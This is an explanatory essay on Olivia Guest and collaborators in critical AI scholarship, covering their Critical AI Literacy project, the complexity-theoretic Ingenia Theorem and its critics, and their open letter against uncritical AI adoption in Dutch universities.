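# Olivia Guest and her collaborators in critical AI scholarship

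## Who works with Olivia Guest, and on what?

Olivia Guest is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, who studies the mind by writing theories of it as computer models. Guest moved from Cyprus to the United Kingdom in 2006, took a degree in computer science at York and a master's in cognitive and decision sciences at University College London, and finished a doctorate at Birkbeck in 2014 on computational models of semantic memory, the memory for facts and meanings. Research posts followed at Oxford, University College London and RISE, an EU-funded research centre in Nicosia. Guest also left academia for a time because it was so hard on junior people, especially women, and describes the return in a Radboud University interview, *The Educational Passion of Olivia Guest*. Guest became an assistant professor at Radboud in 2021 and was an associate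 professor by 2026. Guest's Radboud staff page, *Dr O. Guest (Olivia)*, lists the main research interests as the role of computational models in science, how people form categories and concepts, and a critical perspective on trends and ideological positions in AI.

That critical work belongs to a wider field, critical AI scholarship, which questions the concepts, claims and interests behind AI, as well as its social effects, and does not take its adoption for granted. A critical scholar may ask who wanted a system, why its description uses the word "intelligence", and who is harmed by it, while an engineer asks how to make it more accurate. In a call for a 2026 conference panel on NomadIT, a site for academic conferences, the organisers list some of the field's methods, including fieldwork inside laboratories, maps of public controversies, close readings of computer science papers, and histories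 of particular techniques. They also repeat a complaint from within the field that critics too often accept "AI" as one definite thing and so concede much of the argument at the start. The field extends beyond Radboud, as does the phrase "critical AI literacies". Researchers at Rutgers University in the United States publish a student guide to the subject under that name and run an interdisciplinary journal, Critical AI.

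Guest came to critical AI scholarship from technical research. *Publications*, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' list of Guest's papers from 2014 to 2023, includes work on what brain scans can reveal about neural codes, on how to simulate brain damage in artificial neural networks, and on a program that draws compact voting districts. In 2021 Guest and four colleagues audited five commercial image-tagging services with pictures of people set against gender-stereotyped backgrounds. Adding a background made three services worse at inferring gender. The other two could handle person and background together, but the one that was better at recognising gender also matched human stereotypes more closely.

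Joint papers, teaching and signatures connect the people in Guest's circle, which has no unifying organisation or membership list. These ties differ considerably from one collaborator to the next.

### Four working partnerships

Guest moved to the Netherlands in 2020 to work with Andrea E. Martin, who studies language and the brain at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen. They work on metatheory, the study of how scientists build, compare and reason from theories and models. In their 2021 paper, *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, they urge psychologists to write their theories as working models, because writing a program forces them to spell out intuitions that otherwise stay unexamined. Guest and Martin predict that more findings will fail to replicate if psychologists keep avoiding such models. A 2023 paper examines how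 researchers reason from artificial neural networks to brains and back, and two more papers followed in 2025. Because the collaboration began with a call for more computational modelling, the later criticism of AI is hard to attribute to a dislike of computers.

Guest has also worked with Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist now known for audits of AI data sets. In *Towards decolonising computational sciences*, Birhane and Guest (2020) want to rid fields such as psychology, statistics and machine learning of assumptions and hierarchies that go back to colonial rule. They think this takes two basic steps. Researchers must first recognise that the present system inherited hostile and oppressive behaviour towards women of colour and still enacts it. They must also give up the idea that focusing on individuals can solve systemic problems.

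Birhane and Guest trace the field's inheritance to famous statisticians and geneticists who were eugenicists, including Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher. As a recent example, they counted 47 papers that Springer put online in 2020 alone claiming to have built algorithms that "predict gender". They also ran three pixelated pictures of Birhane's face through a program that reconstructs sharp faces, and the results were no longer recognisable as a Black woman. They write that better testing might have caught this, but they see a deeper cause in a field that treats white and male as the standard.

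Birhane and Guest argue against diversity boards by distinguishing persons from systems. Institutions that admit to a problem often appoint such a board and often fill it with white women, reasoning that women suffer under the system and so involving them repairs it. Birhane and Guest answer that white women also benefit from being white and cannot stand in for everybody else. They argue that appointing Black women does not solve the problem either, because it encourages the belief that a few individuals can mend a structure, and those individuals learned their science inside that structure, often with no training in how to recognise what it does. These appointees may end up harming themselves and the people they are supposed to represent. In Birhane and Guest's view, a representative staff is a by-product of a healthy field and cannot create one.

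The argument is serious but contains little direct evidence about boards. When Birhane and Guest call the approach naive and even harmful, they cite a study of online diversity training, which is a different approach. Disagreement is also hard to count as evidence against them, because if a Black woman in the field defends its institutions, they can attribute that to conditioning. They make a stronger case for a practical proposal, that journals adopt strict review rules against racist pseudoscience so that junior researchers no longer have to campaign for retractions.

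The people Birhane and Guest thank for discussing or commenting on drafts include Martin; Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist prominent in AI ethics; and Iris van Rooij, a professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud. An acknowledgement is a weak connection and doesn't imply agreement with the paper's conclusions. But it shows that Guest was in contact with van Rooij before taking the job at Radboud, because Guest's addresses on the paper are in Nicosia and London.

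Van Rooij now heads the department of Cognitive Science and AI there, and has worked with Guest on a wider range of topics than any other collaborator. With four others they wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which contains a mathematical argument about the limits of building human-like AI. That September they presented its message to the public in a university press release, "Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a proposed system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) In a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, Guest and van Rooij also warn colleagues against substituting AI systems for human thinking in research. Radboud University announced the paper in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

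Marcela Suarez, the remaining collaborator, works more on politics than on modelling. She lectures at Radboud's School of Artificial Intelligence on critical intersectional perspectives, which examine how racism, sexism, ableism and other kinds of exclusion act together. She and Guest share an interest in sustainability and teaching. In *Critical AI Literacy*, Suarez, Barbara Müller (a communication researcher at Radboud), Guest and van Rooij ask how universities can avoid being "coopted and corrupted" by the AI industry's agendas. The piece came out on 12 June 2025, and within about two weeks its authors had helped to run a summer school and send an open letter.

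### The Critical AI Literacy project

Much of this joint work is based in a Radboud research project called Critical AI Literacy (CAIL). The group uses the term for the knowledge a person needs to judge claims about AI and to refuse or reclaim the technology. On Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, the team commits itself to scientific integrity, sustainability, diversity, digital sovereignty and democracy, and says it wants students, academics and professionals to find ways of "resisting or reclaiming AI" in their own work. The team draws on computer science, cognitive science, political science and the humanities. It also aims to reach people outside the university. Radboud University's *The CAIL research project in the media* (2025) mentions teaching materials for primary and secondary school children, teachers, school leaders and board members.

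CAIL begins its page with a list of harms that it says AI is already being used to cause, among them hollowed-out public institutions, misinformation and professionals losing their skills. The three references for that list are all papers by members of the group. Readers who want independent support would have to look in those papers, which may well cite outside evidence.

The teaching has changed in tone over a year. The website *Summer School Critical AI Literacy* lists Suarez, Müller, van Rooij and Johan Kwisthout, a Radboud professor who works on probabilistic models, as organisers of a course held from 23 to 27 June 2025. Guest was not an organiser, but "Reclaiming AI" was set reading for a session on resisting hype. The course was meant for present and future policymakers and people who use AI, and the organisers promised to help them make informed decisions about fitting AI into a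 sustainability strategy. They granted that recent tools opened "exciting new opportunities". After an introduction to the technology, participants studied its supply chain, from labour conditions to environmental damage. In one session they considered whether AI systems could help people make sustainable decisions in a trustworthy way. On the Thursday they drew the conflicts and agreements between their personal values, profession and use of AI.

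Guest, Suarez and van Rooij led the next course, Radboud Summer School's *Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming*, from 22 to 26 June 2026. It had 30 places at €925 each and was aimed at staff, teachers, researchers and students in the public sector. According to the Radboud University course page, participants needed no prior knowledge, but they had to be interested in the subject and willing to carry out a group project "to resist AI hype". The learning objectives included spotting pseudoscientific claims about AI and using the science of human cognition to counter inflated ones. The focus on resistance was a change from the first course, which helped people decide whether and how to use AI. The courses also had different audiences, which may account for part of the change.

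The project held a symposium between the two schools, "Empowering people to resist hype and harms in the age of AI", with recordings of the talks online by 15 October 2025. On 10 June 2026, Suarez spoke at a public session at Radboud University with Ileana Camerino, who teaches academic skills there, and two students; three of the group's joint papers served as background reading. Two weeks later, Suarez, van Rooij and two students showed a documentary by Valerie Veatch that traces the origins of AI to eugenics and scientific racism, an event described in Radboud University's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Birhane and Guest had made a related argument about the computational sciences six years earlier.

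What exactly does a critically literate person know? Guest, Suarez and van Rooij gave their answer late in 2025, in *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*. They name five literacies:

- conceptual clarity, or knowing what one means by "AI" in a given sentence;
- critical thinking;
- decoloniality, the effort to notice and undo what colonial rule left behind in ideas and institutions;
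- respecting expertise;
- slow science, which puts careful work before quick output.

The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2025) thinks the list treats symptoms rather than the problem, and that one could equally well build a set of literacies on gender equality, peace, ecological thinking, fairness and global equity.

The objection is stronger against some items than others. Peace is a goal, and nobody becomes literate in it the way one learns to define terms or check an argument. Conceptual clarity and critical thinking are skills, and respect for expertise and slow science are at least working habits. Decoloniality, however, is a political commitment of just the kind that Downes puts on the rival list. A reader who does not share it will want to know why it is included when ecological thinking is not, especially in a project so concerned with sustainability. The group's own practice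 also gives Downes some support. In their statement for the 2026 summer school, the organisers repeat all five terms, call them values, and add a sixth, diversity. A list that can grow like that is probably best read as a declaration of what this group cares about. That need not make it worse, but it does not establish what AI literacy must contain.

### Who signed and who wrote

The open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* has 31 named senders. It is addressed to Dutch universities and dated 27 June 2025, the last day of that year's summer school. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues that appeared by early September 2025, makes the case at greater length. It has 18 authors, 15 of whom are also named as senders of the letter.

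| Collaborator | Main joint subject with Guest | Sent the letter | Co-wrote the position paper | Ran the 2025 school | Ran the 2026 school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | theory and models in cognitive science | no | no | no | no |
| Birhane | decolonising the computational sciences | no | no | no | no |
| van Rooij | limits of AI, hype, psychology | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suarez | AI literacy, sustainability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
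| Müller | AI literacy, sustainability | yes | yes | yes | no |

The letter's 31 senders include a professor of literature, a microbiologist, a researcher at the Leiden Observatory and several specialists in law and ethics, and 16 of them have posts outside Radboud. The paper came from a narrower group, which included 11 of the 15 senders with a Radboud post but only four of the 16 from elsewhere. The other three authors, Natalia Scharfenberg, Dagmar Monett and Jed Brown, had not sent the letter. Scharfenberg, a doctoral candidate at Radboud, had signed it as an ordinary supporter, and the senders had recommended two of Monett's papers in their reading list.

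Mark Dingemanse, a Radboud linguist who sent the letter but did not co-write the paper, has since published *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies* (2026), a study of why people find sense in the fluent output of chatbots. The precedents it discusses include horoscopes and divination.

Martin and Birhane are on neither list. Birhane's absence from the letter is probably because every sender held a post in the Netherlands. The letter's reading list and *Resources*, the reading list of the 2025 summer school, each include two of Birhane's works, one of them the paper with Guest. Martin does work in the Netherlands, in Nijmegen, but neither reading list includes a paper by Martin. This looks like a division of labour, and nothing suggests a quarrel. Guest seems to work with Martin on metatheory for other scientists, and with van Rooij and Suarez on campaigning and teaching.

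## How does cognitive science lead them to reject claims of human-like AI?

Guest and van Rooij work within computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can usefully understand it as one, so they accept that a machine with a human mind is possible in principle. They question whether anyone can build one in practice, and what scientists can conclude when a machine behaves like a person.

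### Two clocks with the same face

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers reason in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that looks for the mechanisms by which nervous systems produce thought and behaviour. Researchers in this field often take an artificial neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units, and compare its activity with brain scans. When the two correlate, they may write that the network "explains" the brain data. Guest and Martin spell out the reasoning that such a conclusion needs:

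- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data (P), then it does what humans do (Q).
- This model correlates with the human data (P).
- Therefore this model does what humans do (Q).

The form is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone in the field would defend the first premise if asked. Researchers actually believe the converse, that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with theirs (Q → P). Inferring Q from a correlation on that basis is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

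To show why the mistake matters, Guest and Martin imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and tell the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening the clockwork clock reveals nothing about how the digital one works. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The problem is harder with brains than with clocks, because nobody has the brain's specification to check against.

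Language research offers a real case. When people hear a steady stream of four-word sentences, their brain activity shows rhythms at one, two and four cycles a second, in time with the sentences, phrases and words. Frank and Yang produced the same pattern with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and builds no sentences. Some researchers took this to mean that the brain builds no sentences either. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* points out that Frank and Yang did not claim this and that their result does not imply it.

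Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the rule selectively, counting successes as evidence of human-likeness but treating failures as problems to fix. If P implied Q, a model that fails to do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Such failures are easy to find. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda in ways that no person notices, and a network will label it a gibbon. Researchers who meet such a case usually decide that the network needs different training or a better design, or that the error is human-like after all.

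The logic is sound, but Guest sometimes concludes more from it than it establishes. A wet street is still evidence of rain, especially if nothing else is likely to have wet it. Similarly, a network's match with brain data is evidence of a shared mechanism to the extent that networks with other mechanisms would have matched less well. Guest and Martin do accept that data can support a theory, and in a footnote they decline to recommend deductive rules for inductive problems.

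Guest (2025) is much less accommodating in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. Guest uses the term "correlationism" for the idea that matching a target, such as human test scores, shows that a system is safe, appropriate or otherwise as it should be, and asks researchers to "roundly reject benchmarks as meaningful". The example of the two clocks does not justify going that far, because behavioural tests can be informative. One such test revealed that a classifier could mistake a panda for a gibbon.

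Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), Guest and Martin distinguish its classical and modern forms, which people easily confuse. The modern form relies on very deep networks and extremely large data sets, and Guest classes it as correlationist. The distinction lets them criticise modern connectionism without condemning other neural network models, such as Guest's own simulations of brain damage.

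Other cognitive scientists expect more from large models. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) predicts that researchers will build models that solve the real problems of natural cognition and then work out how those solutions operate. This partly answers the clock argument, since researchers would examine the models' internal workings. In a Radboud University news item, the critics compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison fits models that researchers use only for prediction, but a network, unlike a tide table, has internal workings to study. The optimists still need a reason to think that human cognition works the same way.

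### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, ask whether an engineer could build a human-like system by training it on human behaviour. They imagine a Dr Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors, any machine learning method is available, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Dr Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

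*Given* a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, *find* a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, written as a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is also in Bₛ. The examples come from D, and each pairs a situation with a behaviour. The small quantities δ and ε only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

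This standard is very low. Suppose people always respond to a given situation with the same yes or no, so that guessing is right half the time. With n = 100 and an advantage of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program would need to be right only 50.01% of the time, and the method would not have to produce such a program on every attempt.

The difficulty is that the number of possible situations grows quickly. Three yes/no facts (is it raining, is the person alone, is there an umbrella) allow eight possible situations, and each further fact doubles that number.

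| Yes/no facts (n) | Possible situations (2ⁿ) | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about a second |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

A large space does not make a problem hard by itself. The rule "say yes whenever the first digit is 1" covers all the situations in the bottom row, and a learner could pick it up from a modest number of examples. So van Rooij and colleagues need a proof, and they get it by reduction: they show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve a problem that theorists already know to be intractable. (A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n.)

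The known problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample strings of n digits, each with a one-digit answer, and receives a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a given length always gets the answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The reduction then runs like this:

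1. Assume that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Feed it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations, the answers as behaviours and the same limit on program length.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

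If a perfect program exists, Dr Ingenia's method will, by assumption, eventually find a program that does better than guessing; otherwise, it will find none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

Like most results of this kind, the result depends on assumptions that nobody has proved, as Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a survey of sceptical arguments about language models. The first assumption, P ≠ NP, is that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. The second, NP ⊄ BPP, is stronger and adds that random choices would not help enough either. It matters because Dr Ingenia's method uses random samples. Most experts believe both assumptions.

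Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is a "decoy" for human cognition and that its performance cannot scale up to human level. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could model each capacity and then join the models together in feasible time, they could feasibly model the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

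Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between theorem and conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The proof therefore rules out only a fast method that works for *every* such distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance problems have "no special connection to human cognition". A method might learn very well from human data but fail on these artificial puzzles, in which case step 2 does not hold.

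Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the labels in place of human behaviour, the proof would show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs, but engineers have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Such tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and human behaviour has structure too. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure may succeed where a general method cannot.

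Guerzhoy has answered two other arguments that might close the gap. Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution D must be efficiently sampleable, but Guerzhoy replies that this still allows cryptographic scrambling functions, which nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. One could also argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human data must include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easy if the data include the written working, and may become as artificial as predicting a coded message without the key if they don't.

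The objection succeeds against the main claim. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers face worse conditions than Dr Ingenia. Real engineers do have worse data, but Dr Ingenia's method has to work for any distribution, a requirement no real engineer's method has to meet. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though Guerzhoy's criticism has since come out in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their paper. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Companies that call it inevitable still need to justify that claim, but this is a far weaker conclusion than that AGI is impossible.

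In the 2026 survey, Guerzhoy also argues from natural history. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is a weaker objection to the theorem, because evolution never had to learn from samples of human behaviour.

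Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish computationalism from what they call makeism, the belief that scientists can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that there is no other way to explain it. Their early example of makeism is Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that machines could already think and would, in the visible future, handle every problem the human mind can. They blame makeism for the later split between AI and psychology, but they still want AI and hope to recover what was useful when the two fields worked together.

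They use sorting as an example. A person, a computer or a set of water pipes can each sort items by several different procedures, so a psychologist who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which procedure produced it. Computer science helps by distinguishing the problem, the procedure and the physical parts that carry it out. It also provides a test for theories. A theory has to change if it implies that people routinely solve a problem that no brain could solve in a lifetime. Simulations are also useful as thought experiments about what a proposed mechanism could do.

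This programme does not depend on the Ingenia Theorem, so Guerzhoy's objection does not undermine it. But the programme carries a version of the same risk. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people actually encounter, and a psychologist who forgets this may reject a good theory.

### A child with a calculator

Guest's 2025 paper changes the subject from what machines are to what they do to the people who use them. Guest defines AI as a relationship between a technology and human cognitive labour, and identifies it in two steps. One first asks whether the artefact appears to take over any part of some mental work, however small. If it does, the relationship is AI. One then asks what kind of relationship it is:

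- *replacement* is neutral and leaves the person's abilities as they were;
- *enhancement* is beneficial and tends to give people new skills;
- *displacement* is harmful, takes skills away or stops people acquiring them, and usually hides other people's work.

The types can overlap. Guest gives the example of a child who can read numbers and press the buttons on a calculator but has not learned to add. Addition is mental work and the calculator does it, so this counts as AI. The child also avoids the practice needed to learn arithmetic, which makes it mostly displacement. The harm shows when the numbers are too big for the calculator and the child has to find somebody who can add. An adult who already learned arithmetic loses little by using a calculator and saves time. Guest places the adult's calculator under enhancement in the text but under replacement in a table, at least in the paper's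 first version, so the categories are not easy to apply even to a simple device.

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers alarm clocks, because they replaced the knocker-uppers who used to wake workers, and Guest also includes the abacus. One advantage of this breadth is that the same sum on the same machine can count as harmful for one user and harmless for another, a difference that no test of the machine alone would reveal. But because the definition is broad enough to include the abacus, it cannot settle whether a chatbot thinks.

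Guest's case against human-like AI therefore also depends on the claim that the apparent intelligence comes from hidden people. Her model is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured from the late eighteenth century with a human player inside the cabinet. Guest sees modern chatbots as more powerful versions of it that rely on programmers, people whose data companies took, and badly paid workers who refine the output. That labour is real, but the comparison is loose because the hidden player chose every move, while a worker who rated a chatbot's answers last year did not write the answer it gives today.

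Guest also classes large language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement when they replace essay writing, art and companionship, and calls them harmful in every case. But her judgement of calculators depends on the user's existing skill at arithmetic, so a user's skill at writing ought to make some difference to how she judges the use of a language model for essays.

### Machine-written proofs

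A mathematical result from autumn 2026 may bear on these arguments. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications, and the proofs establish that the permanent needs more. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

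VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and belongs to the same branch of theory as the Ingenia Theorem, but it does not supply the theorem's missing assumption. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture".

The proofs do not refute the theorem either, because AI-by-Learning measures success by agreement with what people do. People worked on this problem for more than four decades without producing a proof, so a machine that produces one counts as *less* human-like by that measure. The theorem is not about ability, but van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" cognition as a single target, so the new results do count against them. Their forecast that performance cannot scale up has failed in mathematics, at a level above what human experts had managed. In their advice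 to psychologists, van Rooij and Guest also list "AI systems cannot scale" among the things that researchers should realise, which is no longer tenable as a statement about capability.

They could answer that proving theorems is a narrow skill, like chess, which they always allowed machines to have. The range of the recent work makes that answer harder to defend. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It made headway on fewer than one in ten, and all of them were in mathematics. But van Rooij and colleagues list reasoning and problem-solving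 among the capacities that nobody can feasibly reproduce, and a general method produced a good deal of both, at least judging by the results.

Guest's remark that parts of cognition "like the human practice of science" cannot be automated is also too broad, since finding proofs was part of that practice. Hidden workers can't explain these proofs the way the man in the cabinet explained the chess. People wrote the mathematics that the models learned from, but before November nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for them to learn. Guest's warning in the Radboud University news item is more convincing. It is that cognitive scientists who hand theory-building to AI may get stuck in existing theories. Their field has no equivalent of Lean to catch a bad theory.

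The example of the two clocks still holds. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how the system found it. A mathematician and a language model could produce identical proofs by different means, so the proof does not explain how mathematicians think. It does not support the word "decoy" either, because matching output cannot show whether two mechanisms are alike or different. Van Rooij and colleagues relied on the theorem to argue that they differ.

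The definition of AI as a relationship also holds up, but Guest's blanket verdict on language models does not. In Guest's scheme, displacement typically involves unspecified outputs and enhancement involves formally specified ones, and few outputs are as formally specified as a proof in Lean. A complexity theorist who studies the new proofs may learn techniques that nobody had before, while a doctoral student who asks a model for every proof is closer to the child with the calculator.

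## What do they say together about AI hype and industry influence?

Whether a calculator harms a child depends partly on when the school hands it out. Guest and her collaborators have put much of their joint public effort into the equivalent decisions at universities. In the open letter of June 2025, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, they and their fellow senders urged the boards of Dutch universities to stand up to AI hype, that is, to claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence and serve those who sell it. They demanded that universities:

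- resist AI in their own software, "from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple";
- ban students from using AI for assignments, as they already ban essay mills;
- stop normalising the hype and the "lies" in the industry's account of its products;
- strengthen the freedom of staff to apply these standards in teaching, in research and on work computers;
- support critical thinking about AI, without conflicts of interest from industry funding and with refusal always an option.

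They also asked universities to reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies.

By November 2026 the letter had 2,078 signatures, 1,919 of them verified. The signatories include students, a privacy officer, a lawyer and a philosopher from Antwerp, so the total is weak evidence of how opinion divides among Dutch academics. The senders emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board on 8 July 2025, and a year later Guest wrote on the letter's page that the board had still not replied. The university does host the group's research project and summer schools and publicise its papers, so it has hardly suppressed the criticism.

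Rune Norderhaug, a researcher in Sausalito, California, answered them in the counter-letter *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). The only signature on its page is Norderhaug's. Norderhaug copied their last two demands word for word and dropped the other three, so the two sides agree about academic freedom and industry funding, at least in their written demands. Norderhaug also asks universities to protect disabled students' access to tools such as dictation and text-to-speech programs, and rejects the claim that AI weakens thinking, arguing that people have always offloaded mental work, for instance by taking notes, and that this frees them to think about something else.

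The argument about disability has only one signatory, but it points to a real gap. Modern dictation programs use neural networks, so a ban on "AI use" for assignments would cover them if read literally. The senders probably didn't want that, but they didn't define AI or write an exception.

The missing definition also troubled Egon Willighagen, a researcher at Maastricht University. Willighagen's August 2025 blog post, *AI Technologies in Academia*, describes wanting to sign the letter but repeatedly getting stuck on its opening, partly for this reason. The senders write that AI in universities goes against the "spirit" of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. Willighagen looked up the Act, found an exemption for scientific research, and concluded that the law does not apply to academia. That reading is too broad, because the exemption covers only systems developed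 solely for research, not commercial chatbots used in lecture halls.

Willighagen could not accept the classroom ban as written either, arguing that essays are a poor test of what students know because chatbots now write fluent reports, and that a ban may distract universities from finding better tests. But Willighagen thinks teachers who keep setting essays must keep AI out of them, and ends the post by urging readers to sign.

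### The trouble with "generative AI"

Guest and colleagues made the fuller case in their position paper, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in the journal *Digital Culture and Education* in 2026. They argue that phrases like "generative AI" hinder scholarly discussion because they are meant to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. "AI" alone can mean a field of study or a piece of software, so people easily mistake praise for the field as praise for the product.

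The word "generative" is not very specific. In statistics, a generative model represents how a kind of data is distributed, so it could in principle produce new examples. The naive Bayes method behind many early spam filters is generative in this sense, but ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, is not. A university that regulates "generative AI" has therefore not yet said which products it means, and outsiders cannot check what techniques a product uses if the company keeps its code secret.

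This is good advice, but the group does not always follow it. The letter's senders ask for a ban on "AI" without defining it, and Guest's definition, which includes alarm clocks and the abacus, is too broad to help an examination board. The charge of deliberate dazzling also fits advertisers better than researchers, who used "generative" as a technical term long before companies sold chatbot subscriptions.

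Guest and colleagues also reject the idea that the current AI hype is unique. *70 years of AI hype* (2025), a blog post recommending the paper, collects some of the historical quotations they use. In 1955 John McCarthy and others proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working out how machines could use language, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. Thirty years later Tom Athanasiou wrote that the culture of AI "thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures". The quotations show that enthusiasts have been wrong by decades about when advances would come. They are weaker evidence about the products on sale now, because machines can now use language and have recently solved problems that defeated mathematicians.

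### Cigarettes and oil

The group compares AI to tobacco in nearly everything it has written for universities. In the preprint, Guest and colleagues list tobacco, combustion engines and social media as products that society accepted too easily and now regrets. In the published version, they name tobacco and petroleum.

In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest recalls that tobacco companies long pointed to university research they had subsidised as proof that their products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI, which risks distorting knowledge in the same way. Others had already made this connection in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 conference paper on Big Tobacco, Big Tech and the threat to academic integrity. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction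 as neglected AI risks, cites it.

This is the strongest part of the comparison, since it holds even if chatbots are far less harmful than cigarettes. It requires only that researchers who depend on a company have a reason to please it. How much that matters varies with the research. A computer-checked mathematical proof is correct whoever paid for it. A company-funded study of how much pupils gain from the company's own AI tutor requires far more trust from readers, because the company may have influenced which pupils and test were used and which results were reported.

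The comparison is weaker as an argument for abstaining. Cigarettes harm smokers no matter how they smoke, whereas a chatbot's effect seems to depend on what the user asks it to do. Petroleum is a closer match, but it suggests a different policy. Oil is so useful that governments are trying to replace it gradually, and nobody expects universities to stop using it immediately.

Guest and colleagues end the preprint by comparing the refusal of AI to banning smoking from public spaces. *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, a reply on Substack, quotes those lines and objects that abstinence fails. But bans on smoking in public places mainly protect people who don't smoke, and universities have people in a similar position. Reviewers have to read manuscripts full of unchecked machine text, and staff find a chatbot bundled into Microsoft Office after an update. Guest and colleagues complain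 that they had no say in this, and that their employers do not treat refusal as a valid position. A smoke-free room gives non-smokers a choice, so the comparison supports a right to work without AI much better than it supports stopping a colleague from using it at home.

### Who has to be critical, the user or the manufacturer?

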